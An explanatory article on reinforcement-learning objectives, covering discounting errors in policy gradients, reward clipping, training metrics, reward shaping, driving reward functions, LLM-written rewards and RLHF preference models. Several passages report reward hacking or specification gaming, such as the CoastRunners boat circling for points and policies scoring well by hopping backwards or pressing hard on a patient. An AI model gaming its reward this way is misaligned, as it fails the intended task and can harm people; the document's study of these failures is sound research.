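| First | 1 | −1 |
| Second | −2, then 100 | 2, then −100 |

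With γ = 0, only the immediate reward of each decision counts. The first decision pushes p up with strength 2p(1 − p), and the second pushes it down with strength 4p(1 − p). The common update adds the two, so p falls towards 0. The agent ends up always choosing a₂, with a discounted return of −1 and an undiscounted return of −99, the lowest possible values of both. The true gradient multiplies the second push by γ¹ = 0, so the agent would learn to choose a₁, which is best under both objectives.

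A discount factor of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 or higher if episodes are long. The shared probability is a simple case of the parameter sharing in neural networks.

They then checked the papers behind all eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library. All eight leave out the explicit γᵗ, and only one paper pointed this out. The A3C and ACKTR papers gave false formulas for the gradient. The SAC paper claimed that such methods optimise average reward, but the analysis it cited shows this only under a special condition. The theorem doesn't cover every full algorithm in the survey, because several also reuse old data or add other terms to the update.

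### Why leaving out the factor can help

Zhang and colleagues tested the omission with PPO, a widely used algorithm with an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates values. They distinguish three discount factors: γ in the objective, γ_C in the critic, and γ_A, which supplies the factor γ_Aᵗ in the actor's update. In theory all three should be equal, but practitioners usually set γ_A = 1 and γ_C below 1.

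If the true objective is undiscounted, γ_A = 1 is correct and the critic's discount is the mistake. On simulated robots, however, PPO always did best with γ_C below 1. One reason is that a lower γ_C reduces the effect of randomness in distant rewards. To look for other reasons, Zhang and colleagues gave the critic extra sampled transitions, which should average out some of that randomness. With γ_C = 1, the extra data made performance significantly worse in four of six tasks. They conclude that a network trained to predict over a long horizon generalises less well to states it hasn't been trained on.

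If the true objective is discounted, the mistake is omitting γᵗ. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with a corrected version, DisPPO, on 12 tasks, each pairing a simulated robot with a discount factor. PPO still achieved a higher discounted return on eight.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the correct update wastes data. With γ = 0.95, the weights γᵗ over an episode of 1,000 steps add up to only about 20. Later steps hardly matter to the discounted return, but they can still help the network learn useful features. To test this explanation, they built AuxPPO, in which two policies share most of a network. One controls the robot and learns with weights γᵗ. The other learns with weights 1 − γᵗ and never acts, so late steps affect the robot's behaviour only through the shared layers. AuxPPO roughly matched PPO in five of the eight tasks where PPO had done better. In the other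 three, it wasn't clearly better than DisPPO.

They also reversed the sign of every reward after γᵗ fell below 0.05, which happens at step 59 with γ = 0.95. These late rewards barely change the discounted return, but ordinary PPO gives the late decisions full weight. With the reversal, PPO did much worse than both DisPPO and AuxPPO in 10 of 12 tasks. Leaving out γᵗ therefore seems to help when good behaviour late in an episode resembles good behaviour early on. The evidence comes from two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, and the reversal is artificial, so it doesn't show how often the omission does harm in practice.

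### How large the error is

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that the common update still reaches the highest possible J if the policy is a table with separate parameters for each state. They assume that the values are exact and that every state can be a start state. The missing factor changes how much weight each state gets, but with separate parameters the best action in a state doesn't depend on that weight.

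The weights affect how fast the algorithm learns. For a standard kind of table with one best action per state, Wang and colleagues compare the error remaining under the two updates after many steps of the same size. The common update's error divided by the exact update's error approaches the average, over states, of each state's discounted share of visits divided by its undiscounted share. If two states have discounted shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and undiscounted shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio is (1.33 + 0.5)/2 ≈ 0.92, so the common update is slightly faster. If the two sets of shares are swapped, the ratio is 1.375, so the common update is slower.

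For neural networks and other policies with shared parameters, Wang and colleagues bound the difference between the two directions, each scaled so that the weights on states add up to 1. In tasks with episodes, the difference is at most

2G|A|m²R_max(1 − γ) / (1 − α)².

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible absolute value of the reward, and G limits how fast any action probability can change with θ. From any state and under any policy, the probability that the episode is still running after m steps is at most α. A similar bound holds for tasks that never end. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the episodic bound to a tenth of its value.

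The bound is more useful for showing this proportion than for its numerical value. With G = 1, R_max = 1, four actions, m = 100 and α = 0.5, the bound on the difference is 3,200 at γ = 0.99. But an episode then lasts at most 200 steps on average, so neither direction can be longer than 4 × 200 = 800, and the difference can't exceed 1,600.

Wang and colleagues also show that, if J is smooth enough, the common update keeps returning to points where the true gradient is small, within a bound proportional to 1 − γ. But a small gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy. In Nota and Thomas's second example, the slope of the discounted J is 2p(1 − p), which approaches 0 as the agent approaches the worst policy.

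In Wang and colleagues' experiments with neural networks on two small grids and a simulated two-link arm, the common and corrected versions generally behaved more alike as the discount factor γ approached 1. At smaller values of γ, the common version could learn faster, but in some settings the corrected version improved faster at first.

The error can remain even in an environment where the starting state soon stops affecting which state the agent is in. *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (2026) gives a counterexample with two states, 0 and 1, in which the next state is the agent's last action. The agent starts in state 0. Action 1 gives a reward of −0.75 in state 0 and 0.25 in state 1, and action 0 always gives 0. With γ = 0.5, an agent that chooses action 1 half the time in both states gets a common update of exactly zero. But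 the slope of J, scaled by 1 − γ, is −1/16, so the agent would do better to choose action 1 less often.

### Clipped rewards in the early Atari agents

The objective and the score can also differ because the program changes the rewards before the agent learns from them. In 2013, DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games from screen images. The points for one event vary greatly from game to game, so the researchers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 during training. This let them use the same learning rate for all the games, but they acknowledged that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. They still reported scores in the games' own points.

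Atari rewards are whole numbers of points, so clipping turns every gain into 1 and every loss into −1. The agent is then trained to maximise the number of gains minus the number of losses, with later ones discounted. Suppose it has time to hit either three targets worth 10 points each or one target worth 200. The clipped totals are 3 and 1, so the agent learns to hit the small targets and scores 30 points instead of 200.

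In the running example, clipping turns the rewards of 4 and 10 into 1. Taking is then worth 1, and waiting from Near is worth at most 0.8 even without discounting, so the agent always takes. Its average undiscounted score in the original rewards is 4. If both starting states are equally likely, an agent that waits at Near and takes at Far would average 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. More training wouldn't raise the first agent's score to 6, because it is already optimal for the clipped rewards.

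### The "episode reward" in a training log

Stable-Baselines3, the successor to the library that Nota and Thomas surveyed, logs a number named `ep_rew_mean`. Its documentation page *Logger* defines this as the "Mean episodic training reward", averaged over 100 episodes by default. *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.monitor* shows that a component called Monitor stores the reward from each step and adds the rewards up, without discounting, when the episode terminates or reaches a time limit. The "episode reward" is therefore an undiscounted return. The code uses both names for it, as the function `get_episode_rewards` outputs a list called `episode_returns`.

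Monitor is one layer in a stack around the environment, and it adds up the rewards it receives from the layer below. A successful wait in the running example appears in the log as 10 if the program clips rewards above Monitor, and as 1 if it clips them below.

The 100-episode training average also combines returns from several policies, so it doesn't describe any single one. The documentation's sample log shows 77,824 steps after 19 rounds of data collection and updating, or 4,096 steps per round. Episodes in the log last 200 steps on average, so 100 of them cover about five rounds, and the policy changes after each round. The log shows −227 for this average and −157 for a separate evaluation, and neither number is an estimate of the discounted J.

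Other libraries use the words differently. RLinf's *Training Metrics* lists a return and a "reward" divided by the episode's length. If success earns a reward of 1, RLinf logs a success after 50 steps as 0.02 and one after 200 steps as 0.005. Gymnasium's *Recording Agents* prints a list of returns under the label "Episode total rewards". The library gxm records undiscounted and discounted returns under separate names, but it uses J for the undiscounted return of a single episode, whereas many papers use J for an average over episodes.

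### What a paper must state

To reconstruct an objective, a reader needs to know the decision process, the discounting and how episodes end. To compare the objective with the reported score, the reader also needs to know how that score was calculated. Papers often leave some of this out, as Knox and colleagues found for rewards in autonomous driving. A full statement for the running example could look like this.

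| What to state | Running example |
|---|---|
| States, actions and transition probabilities | Near, Far and the four in-between states, with "take" and "wait" |
| Start-state distribution | Near and Far, each with probability 0.5 |
| Reward function, including any shaping, scaling or clipping | 4 for taking; 10 or 0 for the last wait; otherwise 0; no changes in training |
| Discount factor of the objective, and the length of a step | γ = 0.9, one second |
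| Discounting in the algorithm | 0.9 in the value estimates; no γᵗ in the policy update |
| End of an episode | After taking or after the third wait; no time limit |
| Reported score | Mean undiscounted return in the original rewards |
| Evaluation | 1,000 new episodes from the same start-state distribution for each of 30 trained policies, with the spread across policies |

If training has a time limit, the paper should also say whether the limit is part of the task, whether the agent can observe the remaining time, and whether the program bootstraps when the limit ends an episode. Zhang and colleagues, for example, state that their episodes stop after 1,000 steps and that the state includes the time step.

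A reader can work out from the table that the best policy has J = 5.24 and should average about 6 in the reported score. Without the discount factor, the reader couldn't tell whether an agent that scores 4 has failed to learn or has correctly maximised an objective that gives little weight to later rewards.

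## Writing step-by-step rewards for an aim about whole trajectories

A paper can completely state an objective that nobody wants. The natural way to choose rewards is one step at a time, giving good steps a positive number and bad steps a negative one. The learning algorithm then searches for the trajectory with the highest total. The trajectory it finds may be useless even if almost every step in it looked sensible.

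In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experienced practitioners to write reward functions. The participants typically scored each action by how good it was compared with the other actions in that state. Those scores resemble advantages, but the algorithm adds them up as rewards.

In the small examples that follow, some reward function does express the aim, but the designer has written a different one.

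### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose the designer of the running example wants quicker results and adds the same negative constant c to every reward. The differences between single-step rewards stay the same, but taking lasts one step and waiting lasts three. Without discounting, the expected return from Near is therefore 4 + c for taking and 8 + 3c for waiting. The two are equal at c = −2, and below that taking is better. A positive c can also change which action is better. From Far, waiting has an expected return of 1 + 3c, which exceeds the 4 + c for taking when c is above 1.5.

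| c | Near, take | Near, wait | Far, take | Far, wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −8 |
| −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −5 |
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 12.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 7 |

With c = −3 the agent should take everywhere, and with c = 2 it should wait everywhere. If each step really deserves a penalty of 3, taking from Near is the right decision. The constant does harm when the designer assumes it won't change which actions are best, for instance when centring the rewards on zero.

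According to Knox, a shift is harmless if all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length. Tasks that never end and tasks with a fixed number of steps meet this condition, but tasks that stop at a goal or a failure usually don't. The designer of the running example could meet it by making the agent go through two empty steps after taking, with c added to the reward for each. The returns from Near would then be 4 + 3c and 8 + 3c, so c would not change which is larger.

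A constant negative reward per step favours short episodes, including ones that end badly. Suppose a robot loses 1 per step, its goal is 20 steps away, and a ledge is 2 steps away. Falling off the ledge adds a penalty of 10 and ends the episode. The robot's return is −20 if it walks to the goal and −12 if it walks off the ledge. The penalty for falling has to be more than 18 before walking to the goal gives the higher return.

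### Rewards an agent can collect again

Positive rewards cause the opposite problem if the agent can earn them repeatedly. Knox's example is a grid in which the agent should reach a goal square as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 per step expresses this aim correctly, because the return is then minus the number of steps. Suppose instead that the reward is 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. The return is then the number of steps towards the goal, which the agent can increase without limit by stepping back and forth, without ever reaching the goal.

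Discounting limits the value of the loop but may not remove the incentive to loop. For an agent one step from the goal, arriving is worth 1. Stepping away and back forever is worth γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, or γ/(1 − γ²), which is 4.74 at γ = 0.9. A bonus for arriving would have to exceed about 3.7 at γ = 0.9 and about 48.7 at γ = 0.99 to make arriving the better choice. A bonus that worked in a short test with a low discount factor could fail when someone raised γ to make the agent plan further ahead.

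The best-known loop of this kind came from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent they trained on the game's score. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but its average score was about 20% higher than human players'.

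For a human player who wants to win the race, the targets are a reasonable guide to the route and each one deserves some points. The training algorithm had only the points, and it maximised them correctly. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the algorithm. Researchers call it "reward hacking" or "specification gaming", and Knox and colleagues object that both names unfairly blame the agent for a faulty score. (The formal definitions of reward hacking are a separate matter.)

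Knox and colleagues also suggest checking a suspected loophole by comparing the return of a trajectory that contains the unwanted behaviour with the return of the same trajectory, changed as little as possible to remove that behaviour. If the worse trajectory has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. For the boat, one would compare a minute of circling with a minute of racing.

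Penalising bad steps instead of rewarding good ones stops the loop in the grid, but the return can still differ from what the designer cares about. Suppose the agent gets 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for anything else. If it bumps into a wall twice, it loses 2 and arrives two steps late. If it steps away from the goal once and then comes back, it loses 1 and also arrives two steps late. The designer cares only about the delay, so these two trajectories should have the same return.

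Knox recommends choosing rewards so that the return has a plain meaning. If the reward is −1 per step until the goal, the expected return is the negative of the average number of steps to reach it. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. A designer who can't say what the return measures has probably not checked whether it is the right quantity to maximize.

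### Shaping rewards that don't change the aim

A reward only for winning may teach an agent very little, since it might play thousands of games before its first win. Designers therefore add shaping rewards to guide the agent along the way. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough guess at how promising the state is. For a step from s to s′, the agent then receives its ordinary reward plus

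γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The shaping rewards over an episode of T steps have the discounted total

(γΦ(S₁) − Φ(S₀)) + γ(γΦ(S₂) − Φ(S₁)) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ(S_T) − Φ(S_{T−1})).

The first bracket contains γΦ(S₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(S₁), so the two terms cancel. The same happens at every later state before the last, leaving only γᵀΦ(S_T) − Φ(S₀). If the final state has potential 0, the total is −Φ(S₀), which is fixed before the agent acts. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every trajectory from that start by the same amount.

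In the running example with γ = 0.9, let Near, Near-1 and Near-2 have potentials of 3, 5 and 7, and let End have 0. Waiting brings shaping rewards of 1.5, 1.3 and −7, whose discounted total is 1.5 + 0.9 × 1.3 − 0.81 × 7 = −3. Taking brings a single shaping reward of −3. The value of waiting falls from 6.48 to 3.48 and the value of taking falls from 4 to 1, so the difference is still 2.48.

The condition on terminal states is easy to overlook because it seems natural to give the end of a task a high potential. If End had a potential of 20, this would add 0.9 × 20 = 18 to the return from taking and 0.9³ × 20 = 14.58 to the return from waiting. Taking would then be worth 19 and waiting about 18.06, so taking would become the better choice. Without discounting, a single end state with a non-zero potential does no harm, but two end states with different potentials can change the best policy. Setting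 the potential of every terminal state to 0 avoids both problems. If a time limit is part of the task, the state in which time runs out is also terminal.

For a task that never ends, nothing is left over as long as the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ shrinks to zero. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove that in this setting, shaping with potentials is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of two distributions over trajectories if and only if both have the same start-state distribution. In the running example, if Far has a potential of 0, shaping lowers the return for waiting from Near from 6.48 to 3.48 but leaves the return for taking from Far at 4, which reverses their ranking. This doesn't affect any decision, because the agent can't choose where it starts, but it can mislead someone who compares shaped returns across episodes.

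Potentials also fix the reward in the grid example. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 1, a step towards the goal earns 1 and a step away earns −1, which the designer's original reward left out. Going back and forth therefore earns nothing. The shaping rewards on any trajectory that reaches the goal add up to its starting distance from the goal.

An ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy. In the running example, this is 6.48 for Near and 7.2 for Near-1. The first shaped reward is then 4 − 6.48 = −2.48 for taking and 0.9 × 7.2 − 6.48 = 0 for waiting, so an agent that looked only at its next reward would choose correctly. These shaped rewards are the advantages under the best policy, so the experts could safely score each step by its merit if their scores were exactly right. Good steps would then earn 0 on average rather than a positive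 number. A designer who knew all these values wouldn't need a learning algorithm, but even a poor guess at them is safe when the shaping rewards have the form above.

The cancellation works for any policy, including one represented by a neural network, so shaping does not change how policies rank by J. It may still change what a particular algorithm learns, and Knox says people often overlook the method's assumptions. The γ in the shaping rewards must also match the γ of the objective. In the example, the undiscounted shaping total is −4.2 for waiting and −3 for taking, so a training log that sums shaped rewards without discounting would understate waiting by 1.2. Knox advises designers to write the true reward function first, keep any shaping separate, and plot both returns during training.

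### Reward functions for self-driving cars

Published reward functions for autonomous driving rarely follow this advice. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began. They judged that 13 used shaping and 2 more arguably did. The shaping rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, keep away from other vehicles, avoid changing lanes, or steer straight at all times. Each of these is often good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

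The researchers studied ten of the papers in detail, usually with help from the people who wrote them. Eight of these used shaping. None separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe, and only two acknowledged using it. One of those two reported that the cars didn't find the best racing line, partly because the rewards kept them in the middle of the track.

The next check was to compare two trajectories whose order is beyond dispute. Staying parked is better than driving well until crashing halfway to the destination. In Knox's example, a car gets 1 for each of four steps of progress and −1 for a crash, for a return of 3, while a parked car gets 0. The crash has the higher return even though every reward has the right sign.

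Nine of the ten reward functions allowed this comparison, and seven of them gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One function that Knox lists in his lecture gives (v − 40)/40 per step at a speed of v km/h, and −10 for a collision. At 80 km/h the car receives a reward of 1 per step, so ten steps offset the collision penalty.

Knox and colleagues calculated these returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. Discounting would often make the problem worse. If the rewards before a crash are all positive, discounting shrinks the penalty at the end more than it shrinks any of the earlier rewards.

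Ranking a crash below staying parked is a low standard, so the researchers also measured how much risk each reward function tolerates. They looked for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash).

Suppose a successful trip has a return of 100, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If p is the probability of success at which driving and parking have the same expected return, then 0 = 100p − 50(1 − p), so p = 1/3. Driving therefore has the higher expected return whenever fewer than two trips in three end in a crash. This means a very dangerous driver can have a higher expected return than a parked car, even though a crash penalty of half the value of a successful trip may look severe.

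To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometres per crash. There are p/(1 − p) successful trips for each crash, and the trip that ends in the crash counts as half a trip, so the distance per crash is p/(1 − p) + 0.5 trip lengths. At p = 1/3 this is one trip length, so if trips are 10 km long, the car may crash every 10 km.

None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the most cautious one, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for such a teenager would still get a higher expected return by driving than by parking. Their estimate is rough, since it multiplies the crash rate of all drivers of that age by a risk factor of 37 for alcohol, but an error by a factor of ten or even a hundred wouldn't change the result. One of the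 functions was for a racing video game, and they say that real-world standards shouldn't apply to it.

A large crash penalty can teach an agent not to move, because early in training it crashes on most trips and staying parked is its best option. A researcher might defend small penalties for this reason. Knox and colleagues accept the difficulty but reply that the right penalty for learning would then depend on how well the agent currently drives, even though the task does not. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or raising the crash penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value.

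The right penalty for a crash may be very large. If a successful trip is worth 100 and the designer will accept one crash in 100,000 trips, the penalty has to be about 10 million. If the training program then clips rewards to between −1 and 1, a success counts as 1 and a crash as −1, so the expected return stays positive until half of all trips crash.

One way to set such weights without guessing is to measure outcomes in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure it uses to weigh small changes in the risk of death against costs. At that value, a trip worth $20 to a passenger justifies a risk of up to one death in 580,000 trips. Knox and colleagues found no one using a financial objective for autonomous driving, and they note that such an objective would also need prices for discomfort, delay and harm to people outside the car.

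Even progress is hard to score step by step. One natural reward for each step is the share of the route it covers, which gives a complete trip a return of 1. A car that always stops halfway then has an expected return of 0.5, and so does a car that completes half of its trips and cancels the others before they start. Most passengers would much prefer the second car, because it never leaves them stranded.

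### Tuning the rewards by trial and error

The driving researchers had mostly found their reward functions by trial and error. They wrote one, trained an agent, watched it, and changed the numbers until they liked the result. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts from other areas too, and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. This may explain why Knox and colleagues saw no spectacular loopholes like the boat's in the driving papers, since a designer who watches the agent would notice them.

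Step-by-step rewards may end up suiting one training program. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit if it beats an alternative in the setting where someone tuned it but does worse across a wider range of settings. They tested for this with a version of the hungry and thirsty creature whose true score is the number of steps, out of 200, that it spends not hungry. Each reward function assigned one of nine possible rewards to each combination of hunger and thirst. After removing functions that plainly favoured drinking all day, they had 5,196 left.

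Some of these functions led to high true scores with one discount factor, learning rate or algorithm and low scores with another. When the researchers ranked the functions by the scores they produced, the rankings from different settings were largely uncorrelated. Some of this is expected, because changing γ can change which policy is best. But the learning rate only affects how the agent learns, and changing it also changed which reward functions did well. Comparisons between algorithms are therefore suspect if the rewards were tuned with one of them.

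The 30 experts in the user study worked on the same kind of task, each choosing an algorithm, its settings and a reward function to train the best agent they could. Of these experts, 68% overfit their reward function to their choice of algorithm or settings. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy was not the best policy for the task, so more training could take the agent further from what they wanted.

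For example, suppose the creature gets 1 for each step when it is fed, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is both hungry and thirsty. These scores rank the states in the right order. Suppose also that a 20-step round of drinking, walking and eating has 8 steps fed, 4 hungry but not thirsty, and 8 both hungry and thirsty. The round earns 8 + 2 − 8 = 2. If the creature instead stays by the water and never eats, it is always hungry but thirsty for only 2 of the 20 steps, so it earns 18 × 0.5 − 2 = 7.

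Language models can now do much of this tuning. A model writes the reward function as code, a program trains a policy with it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares such methods under equal training budgets. In one round on a task where a robot arm presses a button, a model wrote eight reward functions that all ran without errors, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

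Intuition was also a poor guide to improving these systems. Of 30 design choices the researchers tested, only four clearly helped. Two of these were keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training and giving the language model a summary of the results.

Better scores also didn't guarantee better behaviour. On simulated humanoid robots meant to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies reached at least 75% of the reward available under the benchmark's function, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the training process was at fault, the researchers wrote simple policies by hand. These earned similar rewards by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place, which shows that the reward function itself gives high returns to such movements. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one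 point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The only raters were two of the paper's authors, and they agreed less about naturalness than about whether a policy had completed its task. But their verdict on the humanoids was nearly unanimous, and the hand-written policies show the flaw without relying on subjective ratings.

### Checking the ranking before training

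Much of the cost of trial and error comes from training an agent to find out what a reward function favours. A designer can learn some of this beforehand by ranking a few trajectories and comparing the ranking with their returns. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues turn this comparison into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It takes pairs of trajectories, or of lotteries over trajectories, that a person has compared, and calculates

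(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs for which the person's preference matches the order of the expected returns, and Q is the number for which it is the opposite. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in expected return, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's preferences. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In their example, a safe drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. It therefore ranks above the parked car by expected return, but a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

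The coefficient counts every pair equally, so 0.67 may be misleadingly high, because the one pair in the wrong order decides whether the car goes out at all. Without the gamble, the other three outcomes would be in the right order and the coefficient would be 1. How informative a high value is therefore depends on which outcomes are compared, and when risk is involved, these have to include gambles.

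Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners. Each saw 12 ranked trajectories of the hungry and thirsty creature and chose between two ready-made reward functions, in four rounds per condition. Participants picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time from the reward functions alone, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. They also reported less mental effort with the added information. However, the ranking came from the task's true score, so it was more consistent than the rankings available in most real projects.

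*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) followed with a harder test. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. All of them could see the returns of 15 pairs of trajectories that an expert had compared, and six also saw the coefficient after each change to the weights. Agents trained with the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioners had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not.

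The difference was statistically significant, but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. Participants with the coefficient reported about 30% less workload, although they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. Agents trained on the game's default rewards landed on the pad every time, so even the guided participants had a lot of room for improvement. The same paper then fits the weights to the comparisons automatically, which makes the comparisons part of the training method.

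### Goals instead of rewards

If rewards are this hard to write, people might do better to describe the final state they want. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested this with people who were not AI experts. In the main study, 15 participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. For each video, they tried to produce the same behaviour once by listing the facts that should be true at the end and once by giving points for actions in particular circumstances.

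The participants wrote correct goals in only 17.8% of cases and correct reward functions in 46.7%. Their most common mistake with goals was to include something true only along the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot puts the suitcase down at the end. A reward function can give points for such intermediate steps, whereas a goal can list only facts that hold at the end. Some of the reward functions that Rani and colleagues counted as correct also scored other behaviour just as highly as the intended behaviour.

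The advantage of rewards disappeared in two follow-up studies. When the videos showed which facts stopped being true, five new participants got 73.3% of goals and 66.7% of reward functions right. In a version of the suitcase task where 15 participants gave points for facts rather than actions, both figures were 66.7%. People still preferred goals. In the main study, participants took about 80% longer to write reward functions than goals, and most found goals easier and more intuitive.

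These results count against the idea that ordinary people can't express what they want in numbers. They are still consistent with the experts' failures, because the participants' tasks were much easier. Outcomes didn't depend on chance, each task had only six or seven facts to consider, and the robots couldn't get stuck in loops. The participants therefore never had to weigh a likely success against a possible crash, or notice that an agent could collect the same points twice.

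## What human comparisons measure: return, regret or advantage

A designer who can't write a good reward function can ask people to compare pieces of behaviour instead. Each person watches two short segments of a trajectory, such as a few seconds of a simulated robot walking, and picks the better one. A program then fits a reward function to the choices. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and its best-known use is in training chatbots.

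People comparing examples of behavior see states and actions but no rewards, so a program that learns rewards from their choices needs an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. The usual assumption is that people compare partial returns. If they judge by something else, the program still produces a number for each step, but the numbers aren't rewards, and adding them up may be a mistake.

### Fitting rewards to choices

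Let G₁ and G₂ be the undiscounted partial returns of two segments of equal length. In the usual model, the probability that a person chooses the first segment is

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂)).

The probability of choosing one segment over another is the logistic function of the difference between their partial returns. Equal partial returns give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. People therefore usually choose the segment with the higher partial return, but they make more mistakes when the two returns are close.

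The program starts with a guess at the reward function, adds up the guessed rewards in each segment and calculates the probability of the choice the person made. The loss for that choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 0.73 gives a loss of 0.31, and a probability of 0.27 gives a loss of 1.31. The program adjusts the reward function to minimize the average loss over all the comparisons.

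### Two segments with the same partial return

Suppose an agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both partial returns are −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each segment half the time, although most people would surely pick the first.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a case like this to argue that people judge segments by regret. The regret of a segment measures how far its actions fall short of the best available ones:

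regret = Σ [V\*(S_t) − Q\*(S_t, A_t)], with the sum running over the steps of the segment.

V\* and Q\* are the values under the best policy. Each term is zero for a best action and positive for any other, so regret is the sum of the best policy's advantages with the sign reversed. (Bowling and Elelimy's regret, by contrast, compares an agent's whole policy with an alternative.) The rival model puts regret into the same logistic function:

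P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret₂ − regret₁)).

If the environment involves no chance, Q\*(S_t, A_t) is the reward plus the value of the next state. The values of the states in the middle then cancel, which leaves

regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end)).

| | Two steps towards the goal | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the start | −5 | −5 |
| Value of the end | −3 | −7 |
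| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The regret model predicts that people will choose the first segment 98% of the time.

The two models can also make opposite predictions. In another example from the same paper, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first segment has the higher partial return because the crash would come after it ends, but the second has the lower regret.

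### Good decisions and good luck

When outcomes depend on chance, regret measures the decision rather than its result. The table applies this to the running example without discounting. The best policy waits in Near, which gives a value of 8, and takes in Far, which gives a value of 4. The third column gives the change in expected return, which is the partial return plus V\*(end) minus V\*(start).

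| Episode | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, take | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Near, wait, prize | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Near, wait, nothing | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Far, take | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Far, wait, prize | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Far, wait, nothing | 0 | −4 | 3 |

Waiting in Far is a bad bet that sometimes pays off. Someone who judges by partial return or by the change in expected return prefers a wait that paid off to taking the 4, while someone who judges by regret prefers the 4. When no chance is involved, the change in expected return equals minus the regret, so the models based on these two measures make the same predictions.

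The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best actions. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) objects that people may not know the best policy. It assumes instead that a person adds the rewards in the segment to a rough estimate of how well the agent they are watching will do afterwards. This model also favours the steps towards the goal, but it only requires people to extrapolate from what they have seen.

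### What enough comparisons would reveal

Even if people did judge by partial return, their choices might not show which policy is best. If they never make mistakes, they prefer a successful wait to taking whenever the prize is above 4. But waiting in Near is the better action only if 0.8 times the prize is above 4, so the prize must be above 5. Prizes of 4.5 and 10 therefore lead to the same choices but different best policies. Mistakes help distinguish the two prizes because, under the logistic model, people would choose the prize of 4.5 over the 4 about 62% of the time and the prize of 10 more than 99% of the time.

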